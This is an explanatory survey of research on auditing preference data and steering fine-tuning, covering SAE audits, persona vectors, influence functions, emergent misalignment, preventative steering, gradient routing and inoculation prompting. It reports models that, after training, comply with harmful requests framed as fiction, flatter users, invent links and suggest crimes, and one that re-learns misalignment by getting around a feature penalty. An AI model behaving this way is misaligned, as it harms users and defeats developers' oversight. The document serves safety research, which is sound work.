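Circuit breakers and unlearning target harms that the developer has already identified. A model also learns habits that nobody chose, because its training data happens to reward them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that accompanies the paper by Bhalla and colleagues, compares a preference dataset to a program whose instructions nobody can read. A developer trains a model on 260,000 pairs of responses, then runs some tests. If a safety score has fallen, the developer has to guess which pairs caused the drop. A habit that nobody thought to test for may go unnoticed until users find it.

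The proposed remedy is to run the dataset through the model before training and record which concepts appear in its activations on the preferred and rejected responses. If a concept is consistently stronger in the preferred responses, preference training will probably strengthen it.

A developer could instead ask another language model to read the data. Goodfire argues that such a reader has to guess what the model will learn, while its own approach measures it directly. This claim is slightly too strong, because activations show which concepts separate the two sets of responses, but the prediction that training will act on those concepts still has to be tested.

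### Starting from concepts in the responses

Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example conversations and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. They then ran the SAE over roughly 260,000 Dolci preference pairs. Their first method works as follows:

1. *Group the features.* A single feature can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 groups.
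2. *Cluster the pairs.* For each pair, they added up how often each group was active in the two responses together. They sorted pairs with similar totals into 512 clusters, typically of about 400 pairs.
3. *Score the preference.* A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. It scores +1 if it is present only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over a group is u.
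4. *Compare each cluster with the rest of the data.* The result is Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u outside it).
5. *Check it on two halves.* They recalculated Δ on the odd and even rows of the dataset, kept a result only if both had the same sign, and ranked it by the smaller of the two.

For example, suppose ten features form a "refusal" group and one cluster contains requests for crime stories. In one pair, the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses. Six refusal features are present only in the rejected response and one only in the preferred response, so u = (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If u averages −0.40 in this cluster and +0.05 elsewhere, Δ is −0.45. The hypothesis is that training on these pairs will make the model refuse such requests less often. If Δ is −0.50 in one half and −0.40 in the other, the hypothesis stays on the list with a score of 0.40.

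The second step ignores which response was preferred because clustering pairs by the difference between the responses would have created clusters with lopsided preferences. Any lopsidedness the researchers then found could have come from the clustering itself. The fourth step subtracts the average outside the cluster to remove effects that run through the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses may simply be longer, which makes many features more likely to count as present.

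The split-half check is weaker than it sounds because pure noise has the same sign in both halves half the time, and there are about 417,000 combinations of a feature group and a cluster before the researchers discard the smallest ones. Near-duplicate examples can also land in both halves. Ranking by the smaller effect probably does more to keep noise off the top of the list.

### Starting from prompts

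Whether a pattern found across a dataset is good or bad can depend on which prompts it occurs with. For example, if preferred responses contain more refusals, that is desirable when the prompts are requests for weapons but not when they ask for ordinary advice.

In the second method, Bhalla and colleagues therefore start with the prompts, grouping features that tend to occur in the same ones. They separately group response features whose differences between the preferred and rejected responses vary together. For each prompt group, they select the examples that express it most strongly and test whether the response differences in those examples are unlike those in the rest of the data. This produces hypotheses of the form "when the prompt is about A, training will add more of B to the response".

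In both methods, GPT-5-mini writes a short description of each cluster so that a person can browse the results. Neither method uses the descriptions in its calculations.

### How well the predictions held

The researchers then trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They gave it Dolci prompts before and after training and used the SAE to measure how its responses changed. The first method's predictions matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation between feature groups. The second method's R² was 0.58.

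The first figure is high, but the test conditions were favourable. DPO is designed to make a model's responses resemble the preferred ones, so features that are more common in those responses ought to become more common in the output. The prompts also came from the dataset itself, so the result provides less evidence about surprises on unfamiliar prompts, such as emergent misalignment. A useful comparison would be the R² a developer could get by counting words or formatting marks in the two sets of responses.

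The evidence from particular behaviours is more persuasive. The first method found clusters in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. In one of Goodfire's examples, a user asked for details of an illegal handgun modification for a thriller. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

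The same loss of safety appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one of which was trained on a different preference dataset. DPO made every model comply with more harmful requests. It also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, including ones that look dangerous. So the data seems to have pushed the models toward compliance in general, and a developer who measured only over-refusal would have seen an improvement.

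The second method found a much stranger cluster, made up of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred responses described the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. The fault is minor, but nobody would have written a test for it.

Two other findings are more useful to a developer. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall, but general tests showed little change. Sycophancy increased only on prompts containing nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics, where the model had begun to praise the user. The model also added many more links when asked for resources on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were invented. A grader who saw only the text might well have preferred those answers.

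Bhalla and colleagues tested four such prompt-specific behaviours, and all four increased after DPO. But they picked these four from a long ranked list, so a developer can't infer from the results what share of the list's predictions would be correct.

### Two other ways to score training data

The audit searches for lessons that nobody has specified in advance. Other methods start from a behaviour of interest and search for the training examples that promote it. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed several of these methods on 1,000 examples.

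| Method | What the developer needs first | Cost | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE audit | An SAE for the model | An SAE trained on 750 million tokens, then a pass over the data | Rare patterns and concepts the SAE lacks |
| Persona vector, projection only | A named trait | 57 seconds | Examples that promote the trait without resembling it |
| Persona vector, compared with the model's own answer | A named trait | 142 seconds | The same, but less often |
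| Influence function | A model that already shows the behaviour | 1,161 seconds, plus a large preliminary calculation | Effects that come from many examples together |

At those speeds, scoring 260,000 examples would take about 4 hours, 10 hours and three and a half days for the last three methods.

### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers find it with a difference of means, using responses that show the trait and responses that don't. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used such directions to identify training data that would bring out a trait. By Kowal and colleagues' account, the score for a training example with prompt x and response y is

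score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, a(x, y) is the model's activation on the training response, and y′ is the response the model would have written on its own. Suppose a cruel joke projects to 3.0 on the evil vector, but the model's own answer to that prompt already projects to 2.8. The score is 0.2, because there is little left to learn. A milder insult might project to only 2.0, but if the model's own answer would have been kind and projected to 0.5, the score is 1.5. The version that takes less compute leaves out the second term, so it would rank the joke above the insult.

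Both versions need only the original model, so a developer can use them before any training. The version that takes less compute did surprisingly well on real conversations. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole set raised the model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they kept only the 5% of examples that this version rated safest, the model still scored 67 on the conversation test, and its score for evil was 0.8.

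The method did much worse when the harmful data looked nothing like the trait. One dataset contained school mathematics problems with incorrect solutions. Training on them can make a model more malicious in general, but the errors themselves don't look malicious. The version of the method that needs less compute sometimes failed completely to find the examples responsible, and the fuller version became less reliable.

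The developer also has to choose the right trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screens two kinds of training text, "instructed" and "immersive", by projecting them onto eight trait directions. Both kinds were meant to implant the same seven false facts. The instructed text scored higher than the immersive text on sycophancy for all seven facts and on dishonesty for four, but it tended to score lower on evil. A developer who screened only for evil would have ranked the two kinds of text in the opposite order from one who screened for sycophancy.

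### Influence functions

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if developers trained it again with one example removed or given more weight. Let φ measure the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of a harmful completion. Let b be the gradient of φ with respect to the model's parameters, and g the gradient of the training example's loss. Then

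influence = −b · H⁻¹g

H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If the result is positive, giving the example more weight should make the behaviour more likely.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with b = (1, 2) and g = (−1, −1). If the loss curves equally in both directions, so that H can be ignored, the influence is 3. If it curves four times as sharply along the second parameter, H⁻¹g is (−1, −0.25) and the influence falls to 1.5. Changing that parameter now raises the loss on the rest of the data more quickly, so one example can't move it as far.

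A model with billions of parameters has a Hessian too large to invert, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does for language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, therefore tested the method on small models whose training data they controlled. They removed all the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have taught it, so they should have received high influence scores.

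The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they often lacked the property in question, and the results varied with the kind of property, the model's size and the approximation used. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ordinary keyword search was better at finding the documents that state a fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

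The method looks better in a study of emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained an Olmo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Every example was bad advice, so a filter that only separated good advice from bad could not have distinguished among them.

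However, Paulo and colleagues calculated these scores from answers sampled from the model after it had become misaligned, so this use of influence functions diagnoses misalignment rather than predicting it. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them and only partly carried over to other models.

Kowal and colleagues propose *concept influence*, which combines the two approaches by taking φ to be the projection onto a persona vector. It was better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples behind misalignment in all four of their datasets, including the faulty mathematics, but took just as long to run.

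Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Xiao and Aranguri, does not use gradients. Olmo 2 7B had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers took the average difference in activations between the model's answers before and after DPO, and looked for preference pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and training again reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than removing the pairs that a gradient-based method or a language-model judge picked. Scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. But this method too needs a model that has already learned the unwanted behaviour, and the two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

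### Habits that no particular example teaches

All these methods assume that a habit comes from identifiable training examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that this often isn't true. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 conversations sampled from Dolci and studied seven habits it acquired, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored the conversations with probes, activations, influence functions and a language-model judge, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained the model. With few exceptions, this worked no better than removing conversations at random.

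Fewer than 0.2% of the conversations contained "valid" along with a word such as "feeling". Removing 10% of the data didn't change how often the model reassured users. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold. Most of the habits even appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant-like data would bring out the whole character. If so, someone could read the fine-tuning dataset perfectly and still not find "your feelings are valid" in it. Their experiments used a scaled-down version of the normal training, so the full process might give different results.

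Refusal was one habit that did behave as the data-auditing approach requires. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge had flagged made refusal less common, and training on code alone did not produce it. This fits the Dolci findings quite well, because the most serious fault there was a loss of refusal. Preference pairs may also be easier to audit than example conversations. Both responses in a pair usually come from an assistant, so whatever is common to all assistants largely cancels out.

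### Rare patterns, labels and access

The audit is least reliable for patterns confined to small groups of prompts, which are also the hardest to find by other means. These groups often make up only about 0.1% of Dolci, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason for the second method's lower R². A developer therefore gets a list that mixes real warnings with patterns too weak to matter. The audit also depends on what the model already represents. Goodfire describes it as a search for signals that exist before preference training begins, so it can't predict a behaviour if the model has no internal concept for it or the SAE has no feature for it.

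The written descriptions add another source of error. GPT-5-mini names a cluster of pairs after seeing 50 of its prompts, each cut to the last 600 characters. A wrong name doesn't change the statistics, but it can mislead developers, who read the names to decide what to investigate. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports problems with a related method from Movva and colleagues, which trains an SAE on the differences between preferred and rejected responses. The paper found the published features hard to reproduce using activations from another model, and many of its own features overlapped so much that they received nearly identical descriptions.

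Tracing a fault also requires access that most outsiders don't have. In September 2026, Ai2, which makes Dolci and Olmo, explained that Goodfire had chosen them because Ai2 publishes the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of each model, the training recipes and the tests. Goodfire could therefore change one part of the process and compare the result with an official model. For most commercial models, only the developer could do this. Ai2 has reasons to advertise its openness, but it also confirms an unflattering finding about its own dataset and says that Goodfire traced only part of the safety loss to particular examples.

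Goodfire has more at stake because it is building these techniques into Silico, a platform for companies that train models. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with two Goodfire staff, puts the company's valuation at $1.25 billion after a $150 million funding round. The comparison of methods in *Concept Influence* is not wholly independent either, since its first author, Matthew Kowal, also co-wrote the Goodfire paper.

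In at least one place, Goodfire's post makes a stronger claim than the paper. The researchers altered about 5% of the training data so that responses mentioned goblins, and after training the model mentioned them in about half its answers on one set of tests. The post presents this as proof that the method can find a known fault and fix it. In the paper, the experiment tests the fixes. The researchers built a goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so they already knew what they were looking for. A stricter test would have one team plant several habits in a dataset and another team use the audit to search for them without being told what they were.

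## Changing what a model learns during fine-tuning

An audit like the one of Dolci gives a developer a list of the habits that training is likely to teach. The developer then has to keep the model from learning the unwanted ones while letting it learn the rest. Rosser and Lee found that deleting the examples responsible often doesn't work. Deletion can also remove something useful, because one example may teach both useful and harmful things. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training itself. Many test their methods on emergent misalignment, because there the same examples teach a narrow habit and a much broader one.

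### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

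Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also made models broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and can't specify a malicious character, so the models had probably learned one before this training.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found signs of that character by comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that controlled misalignment best was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

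This suggests that a model can make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it, and that the same character also recommends robbing banks. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with one feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

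The toxic persona feature can also serve as an early warning of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature had already become more active when only 5% of the data was bad.

The damage was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the retraining seems to have suppressed the character without removing what the model learned from the insecure code. Recovery was less complete in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), where a round of harmless fine-tuning lowered an agent's misalignment score only from 70.7 to 40.8.

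Developers may not need to look inside a model to prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Other researchers have produced the effect in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so its frequency must depend heavily on the data and the test. But early stopping takes almost no extra work, so a more elaborate method should have to outperform it to justify the added effort.

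### How a reward tilts a model

Training against a reward ideally multiplies each completion's probability under the starting model p₀ by exp(r/β), up to rescaling, as explained earlier. This tilts the model toward completions that score well, and a smaller β makes the tilt steeper. If the reward is a sum of a part the developer wants and a part nobody intended, the tilt is a product:

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(r_wanted / β) · exp(r_unwanted / β)

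Bhalla and colleagues describe a whole family of training methods as ways of cancelling the last factor. They call this "explaining away" a concept.

Suppose a model has two equally likely and equally good answers, but one flatters the user and graders wrongly give it 1 extra point. With β = 0.5, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4, so the model gives that answer 7.4/8.4 = about 88% of the time. The developer can subtract a flattery score from the reward, but the result depends on how accurate that score is.

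| Correction | Extra reward left | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 88% |
| Score catches half the flattery | 0.5 | 73% |
| Exact score | 0 | 50% |
| Exact score, subtracted 1.5 times over | −0.5 | 27% |

Using a score that detects half the flattery removes only about 40% of the excess. Overcorrecting makes flattery rarer than it was before training, which may be what the developer wants.

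The formula has two practical limits. It treats the properties of an answer as independent, but a flattery score may also rise with ordinary warmth, and subtracting it would then make the model colder. It also describes only the result of perfect training, not how the model changes along the way.

### Six interventions

The interventions act at different points in training.

| Intervention | During training, the developer | Afterwards, the developer |
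| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventative steering | adds the trait's direction to the activations | stops adding it |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | removes the concept's directions from the activations | stops removing them |
| Gradient routing | limits which parameters each kind of text can change | deletes the parameters set aside for unwanted text |
| Reward shaping | subtracts a score for the trait from the reward | does nothing more |
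| Data filtering | drops examples or tokens that score highly for the trait | does nothing more |
| Inoculation prompting | adds a prompt that asks for the trait | drops the prompt |

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. Reward shaping and data filtering need a score, which can come from a probe or an SAE feature but could also come from another language model.

### Adding a bad trait to keep it out

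Preventative steering comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' work on persona vectors. To stop a model from becoming evil, the developer adds the "evil" direction to its activations throughout fine-tuning, even though this sounds like it would make the model worse.

Adding the evil vector during training can keep a model from becoming more evil, or even make it less evil, as a toy example shows. Suppose the training text fits best when the model's activations project to 3 on the evil direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training moves it to 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so the model has nothing to learn along that direction and is still at 1 when the vector is removed. If the developer adds 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own contribution to −1 to bring the total back to 3. Without the vector, the model is now less evil than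 when it started.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found much the same pattern in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on evil answers gave the model an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering, which adds an evil vector to the activations during training, lowered the score to 33.3, while a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. Early in training, the gradient pushed activations toward evil without the evil vector and away from evil with it. After training, the steered model's activations projected less onto the evil direction than the original model's did, even with the vector removed.

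A weak vector makes the bad text less surprising, so less of it remains to be learned. Researchers often explain these methods this way, but the explanation doesn't hold for stronger vectors. At the strength Grant and colleagues mainly used, the vector made the training text harder to predict, about as much as a random vector did, and still protected the model. In the toy example, this corresponds to the developer adding too much and training moving the model in the opposite direction.

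The push back also explains how steering can remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had made evil and trained it further on evil data. It finished 61 points less evil with steering than without. Inoculation prompts, drawn at random from a set of three, changed the result by less than a point.

They also changed the gradient directly. When they forced its component along the evil direction to point away from evil, one pass through the evil data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they deleted that component, the score was 89.6. Removing the push toward a trait is therefore not enough, because the model can learn the trait through other directions. The reversed push also explains only part of how preventative steering works, since deleting the component during steered training weakened the protection without eliminating it (the score rose from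 23.6 to 43.2).

Still, the explanation led to a prediction that would not have been obvious from outputs alone. Before any fine-tuning, the gradients indicated that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy, but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. Both predictions were right, as the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector left evil at 81.4. The gradients predicted hallucination poorly, because they shifted strongly but the trait fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

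Preventative steering can also weaken other behavior that a model learns from the same training data. When Grant and colleagues put all the evil answers in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99% of its text in capitals, while a model trained with steering wrote 51%. This would be a drawback for a developer who wanted the model to write in capitals.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether preventative steering changes refusal, which earlier tests had not measured. They fine-tuned three models on data showing hallucination or sycophancy. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 61.0% to 22.0% for a Llama model and from 91.2% to 6.3% for the largest Qwen model, although the hallucination score stayed at 70 or above. Fine-tuning on the hallucination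 data had weakened refusal, so the steering may mostly have limited that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that differed between benchmarks. On Llama, harmful requests succeeded more often on one benchmark and less often on another. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in refusal. Each result comes from a single training run.

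### Removing a concept, or giving it a place of its own

Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. At every training step, the developer removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from the model's activations. This also removes anything the model adds along those directions, so strengthening the concept there can't help it fit the data. The developer hopes the model will learn a better way to fit the data and keep using it after the removal stops.

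Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls which parameters store it. In ordinary training, each example changes every parameter that could reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets the update through and 0 blocks it. The model still reads and predicts text as usual.

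In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model so that, in its middle layers, learning from the word "California" could pass through only one of the numbers in each activation. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted learning from those words. They call this *absorption*. Once part of a network handles a subject, related text tends to use and strengthen the same part.

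Absorption matters because labels are never complete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model on children's stories, routed words from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed what the model had learned about the subject better than training from scratch without the labelled stories. Filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training data, but routing can still draw what the model learns from them into the neurons that will be deleted.

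The drawback is that Cloud and colleagues routed gradients from the start of pretraining, in models of at most 0.7 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refines the method by masking parameter updates instead of activations, since masking activations disturbs learning in other parameters and lets some of the unwanted knowledge leak into them. The refined method also trains the rest of the model to work when the set-aside parameters are switched off.

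*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applies the idea to an already trained model made of many "experts". Hazardous text updates only a few designated experts, and general text updates only the original ones. The designated experts are switched off for general text, so the original experts learn to process it without them. Training no longer reinforces the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts, so it decays. The developer can then delete the designated experts.

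### Changing the reward, the data or the prompt

Reward shaping applies the tilt formula most directly. If s(x, y) measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait, the developer trains on

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. DPO has no separate reward, so the correction goes into its loss. With P and N as the new model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers relative to the original's, the loss becomes

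−log σ(β log P − β log N + λ[s(preferred) − s(rejected)])

At the start of training, P = N = 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher for flattery and λ = 1, the loss is 0.13 instead of 0.69, and the pair's gradient is about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Flattery accounts for most of the preference, so the model learns little from the pair. A pair whose answers are equally flattering trains the model as usual.

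Data filtering uses the same kind of score to decide which whole examples or single tokens to remove. Removing tokens works well for a habit such as using emoji, which appears at identifiable points, but much less well for overconfidence, which is spread throughout an answer.

*Inoculation prompting* changes only the training text. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and removed it after training, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so training did little to change the model's default language.

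The same approach works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples when fine-tuning models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on strange tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit but were much less misaligned than models trained without the prompt. The prompt's meaning mattered, since one that resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention flawed code gave no protection.

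Inoculation prompting takes very little effort, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment caused by cheating in realistic reinforcement learning by 75–90%. But an inoculated model may still have the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in a model they had inoculated.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that prompts negating the inoculation prompt, or just sharing its keywords, could do this too. That is a serious weakness, since a company might well tell its assistant not to be evil. They also point out that inoculation needs a model that will show the trait on request. It failed to stop training from teaching hate speech to a model that had refused to write any, or a cipher to a model that could not yet use it.

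Their alternative is to train a small add-on that shows the bad trait, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. This works for the cipher because a developer can train an add-on to do something that no prompt would produce. Across nine settings, the add-ons gave the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting came next, ahead of concept ablation and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The margins of error were too wide for a firm ranking.

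### Trials on a full preference dataset

Most of these studies use small datasets built to teach a model an unwanted behavior. Bhalla and colleagues tried four of the interventions in a realistic training process using the Dolci data. They left out gradient routing and used steering in place of concept ablation.

The first experiments used habits planted in 5% of the data: goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict. Llama 3.1 8B learned each habit. Reward shaping, preventative steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the habits substantially, though by different amounts. Removing tokens was less reliable, except for goblins, which a filter can find word by word.

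Next they tried to reduce five kinds of formatting that DPO had increased: bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and long dashes. A program can count these exactly, so the results don't depend on a grader's opinion. They targeted one kind at a time and measured all five each time. Reward shaping and token filtering brought formatting closest to its level before DPO, with little loss of accuracy on general tests.

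But fixing one habit usually changed the others. A linear probe trained to detect bold type seemed to respond to decorated text in general. SAE features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the target habit less. This may be because an SAE splits "bold" into several narrower features, such as bold in web text and bold in mathematical documents, and a developer who picks one of them misses the rest. Side effects hardly matter if the developer wants plainer text anyway, but they matter a lot if the model should stop using emoji and keep its tables.

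The safety trials covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO on Dolci had made them comply with more harmful requests, and the researchers wanted to restore refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests. Reward shaping did this most consistently. Unlike filtering, which can only remove a bad lesson, it also lets a developer increase λ to make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from these trials.

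Steering worked less well than expected from results on smaller datasets. Bhalla and colleagues first applied it to the preferred responses to strengthen refusal. After training, adding the refusal direction to the model had less effect than before. They suspect that the data trained the model to comply while steering pushed it toward refusal, and that the model adapted by relying less on that direction.

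They then steered toward refusal on the rejected responses instead. In many of these pairs the rejected response is a refusal, and DPO lowers its probability. If the added vector already accounts for the refusal, training should do less to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Steering this way worked better and left the direction more usable. A developer who plans to use the refusal direction later, to monitor or steer the finished model, would have to check whether training had damaged it.

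The last trials covered four habits that appeared only with particular prompts: praising users' dubious physics, writing the fan fiction about gas and dead fish, inventing links on sensitive subjects, and naming the benchmark a test question came from. Bhalla and colleagues report the best intervention for each. All four habits became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable.

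DPO still made this kind of fan fiction somewhat more common after the offending preference pairs were removed. An earlier stage of training contained many more examples of such stories, so the model could already write them. Anything in the preference data that encouraged fan fiction in general could then have brought them back. Flattery about physics is similarly hard to separate from flattery in general, and Dolci contains few other examples of flattery that would help distinguish the two. A developer can therefore find a habit with an audit, confirm that training causes it, and still lack a good way to remove it.

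### Pirate-speak and the easier path

A single training text can teach a model several things, as in Goodfire's example of arithmetic written in pirate-speak. To list what such a text would teach, Goodfire multiplies each SAE feature's activation by the gradient's component along that feature's direction, then averages over the text. Besides arithmetic and pirate talk, the list includes encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

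Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate-speak. Every training text is in pirate-speak, so any other change that makes "arr" and "matey" more likely still lowers the loss. Grant and colleagues saw the same result when they deleted the evil component.

Goodfire's rule is therefore not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss. Preventative steering follows this rule by supplying the pirate talk from outside, so that the model can fit the text without learning to produce it. Gradient routing follows it by letting the model learn pirate talk in parameters that the developer will delete. Goodfire names both methods as inspirations but doesn't give the algorithm it would use. It also concedes that a developer could solve this toy problem by rewriting the examples in plain English. Goodfire applies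 the same rule to reinforcement learning on a detector's score.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the rule more precise in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. If the model can only do well on the data by getting around an intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. If the model could also do well by learning what the developer wants, learning that only has to be easier than getting around the intervention. Nanda, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, says that project's results partly support this.

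By this argument, emergent misalignment should be easier to prevent than pirate-speak. To fit pirate text, a model has to learn to write like a pirate unless something else supplies the style. But it can learn to give bad car advice without becoming evil, so the developer only has to make the evil character a less convenient way to fit the data.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested something close to this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice, which made about 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. They then used steering to find 20 SAE features that could both cause the misalignment and repair it, and trained the model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

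λ · max(0, f − f₀)²

where f is its activity in the new model and f₀ its activity in the original. If f₀ = 1, a rise to 3 costs 4λ and a fall to 0.5 costs nothing. The penalty works in reverse for features that weaken with misalignment.

Using the features found for financial advice, they trained models on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. On average, one setting of λ cut misalignment by 93%, but incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the models were 4.1% worse at the narrow task. Penalising random features, or the features that had changed most, worked less well or not at all, so identifying the features that cause misalignment made a difference.

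Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method achieved a better trade-off than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Riché and colleagues object to tests of this type because, when the wanted habit is a narrow version of the unwanted one, any method that stops a model from generalising looks good, even though developers usually want models to generalise. Each group found its own method best.

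Those results come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It returned even when they froze every layer after the penalised one, so changes to later layers weren't needed to get around the penalty. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model generated each token removed the misalignment. The model was apparently representing the same bad character in that layer through features outside the original 20.

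This is consistent with Nanda's argument if the evil character still helps the model fit the data a little better than the narrow habit alone. A penalty on 20 features makes the character harder to learn for a while, but with enough training the model learns it through other features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the layer again, found more features that could control misalignment, and penalised both sets. Misalignment stayed lower in the next long run. A developer who trains for only one pass may not need the second set, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that later passes add little to performance on the task.

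## Rewarding a model for what a detector reads inside it

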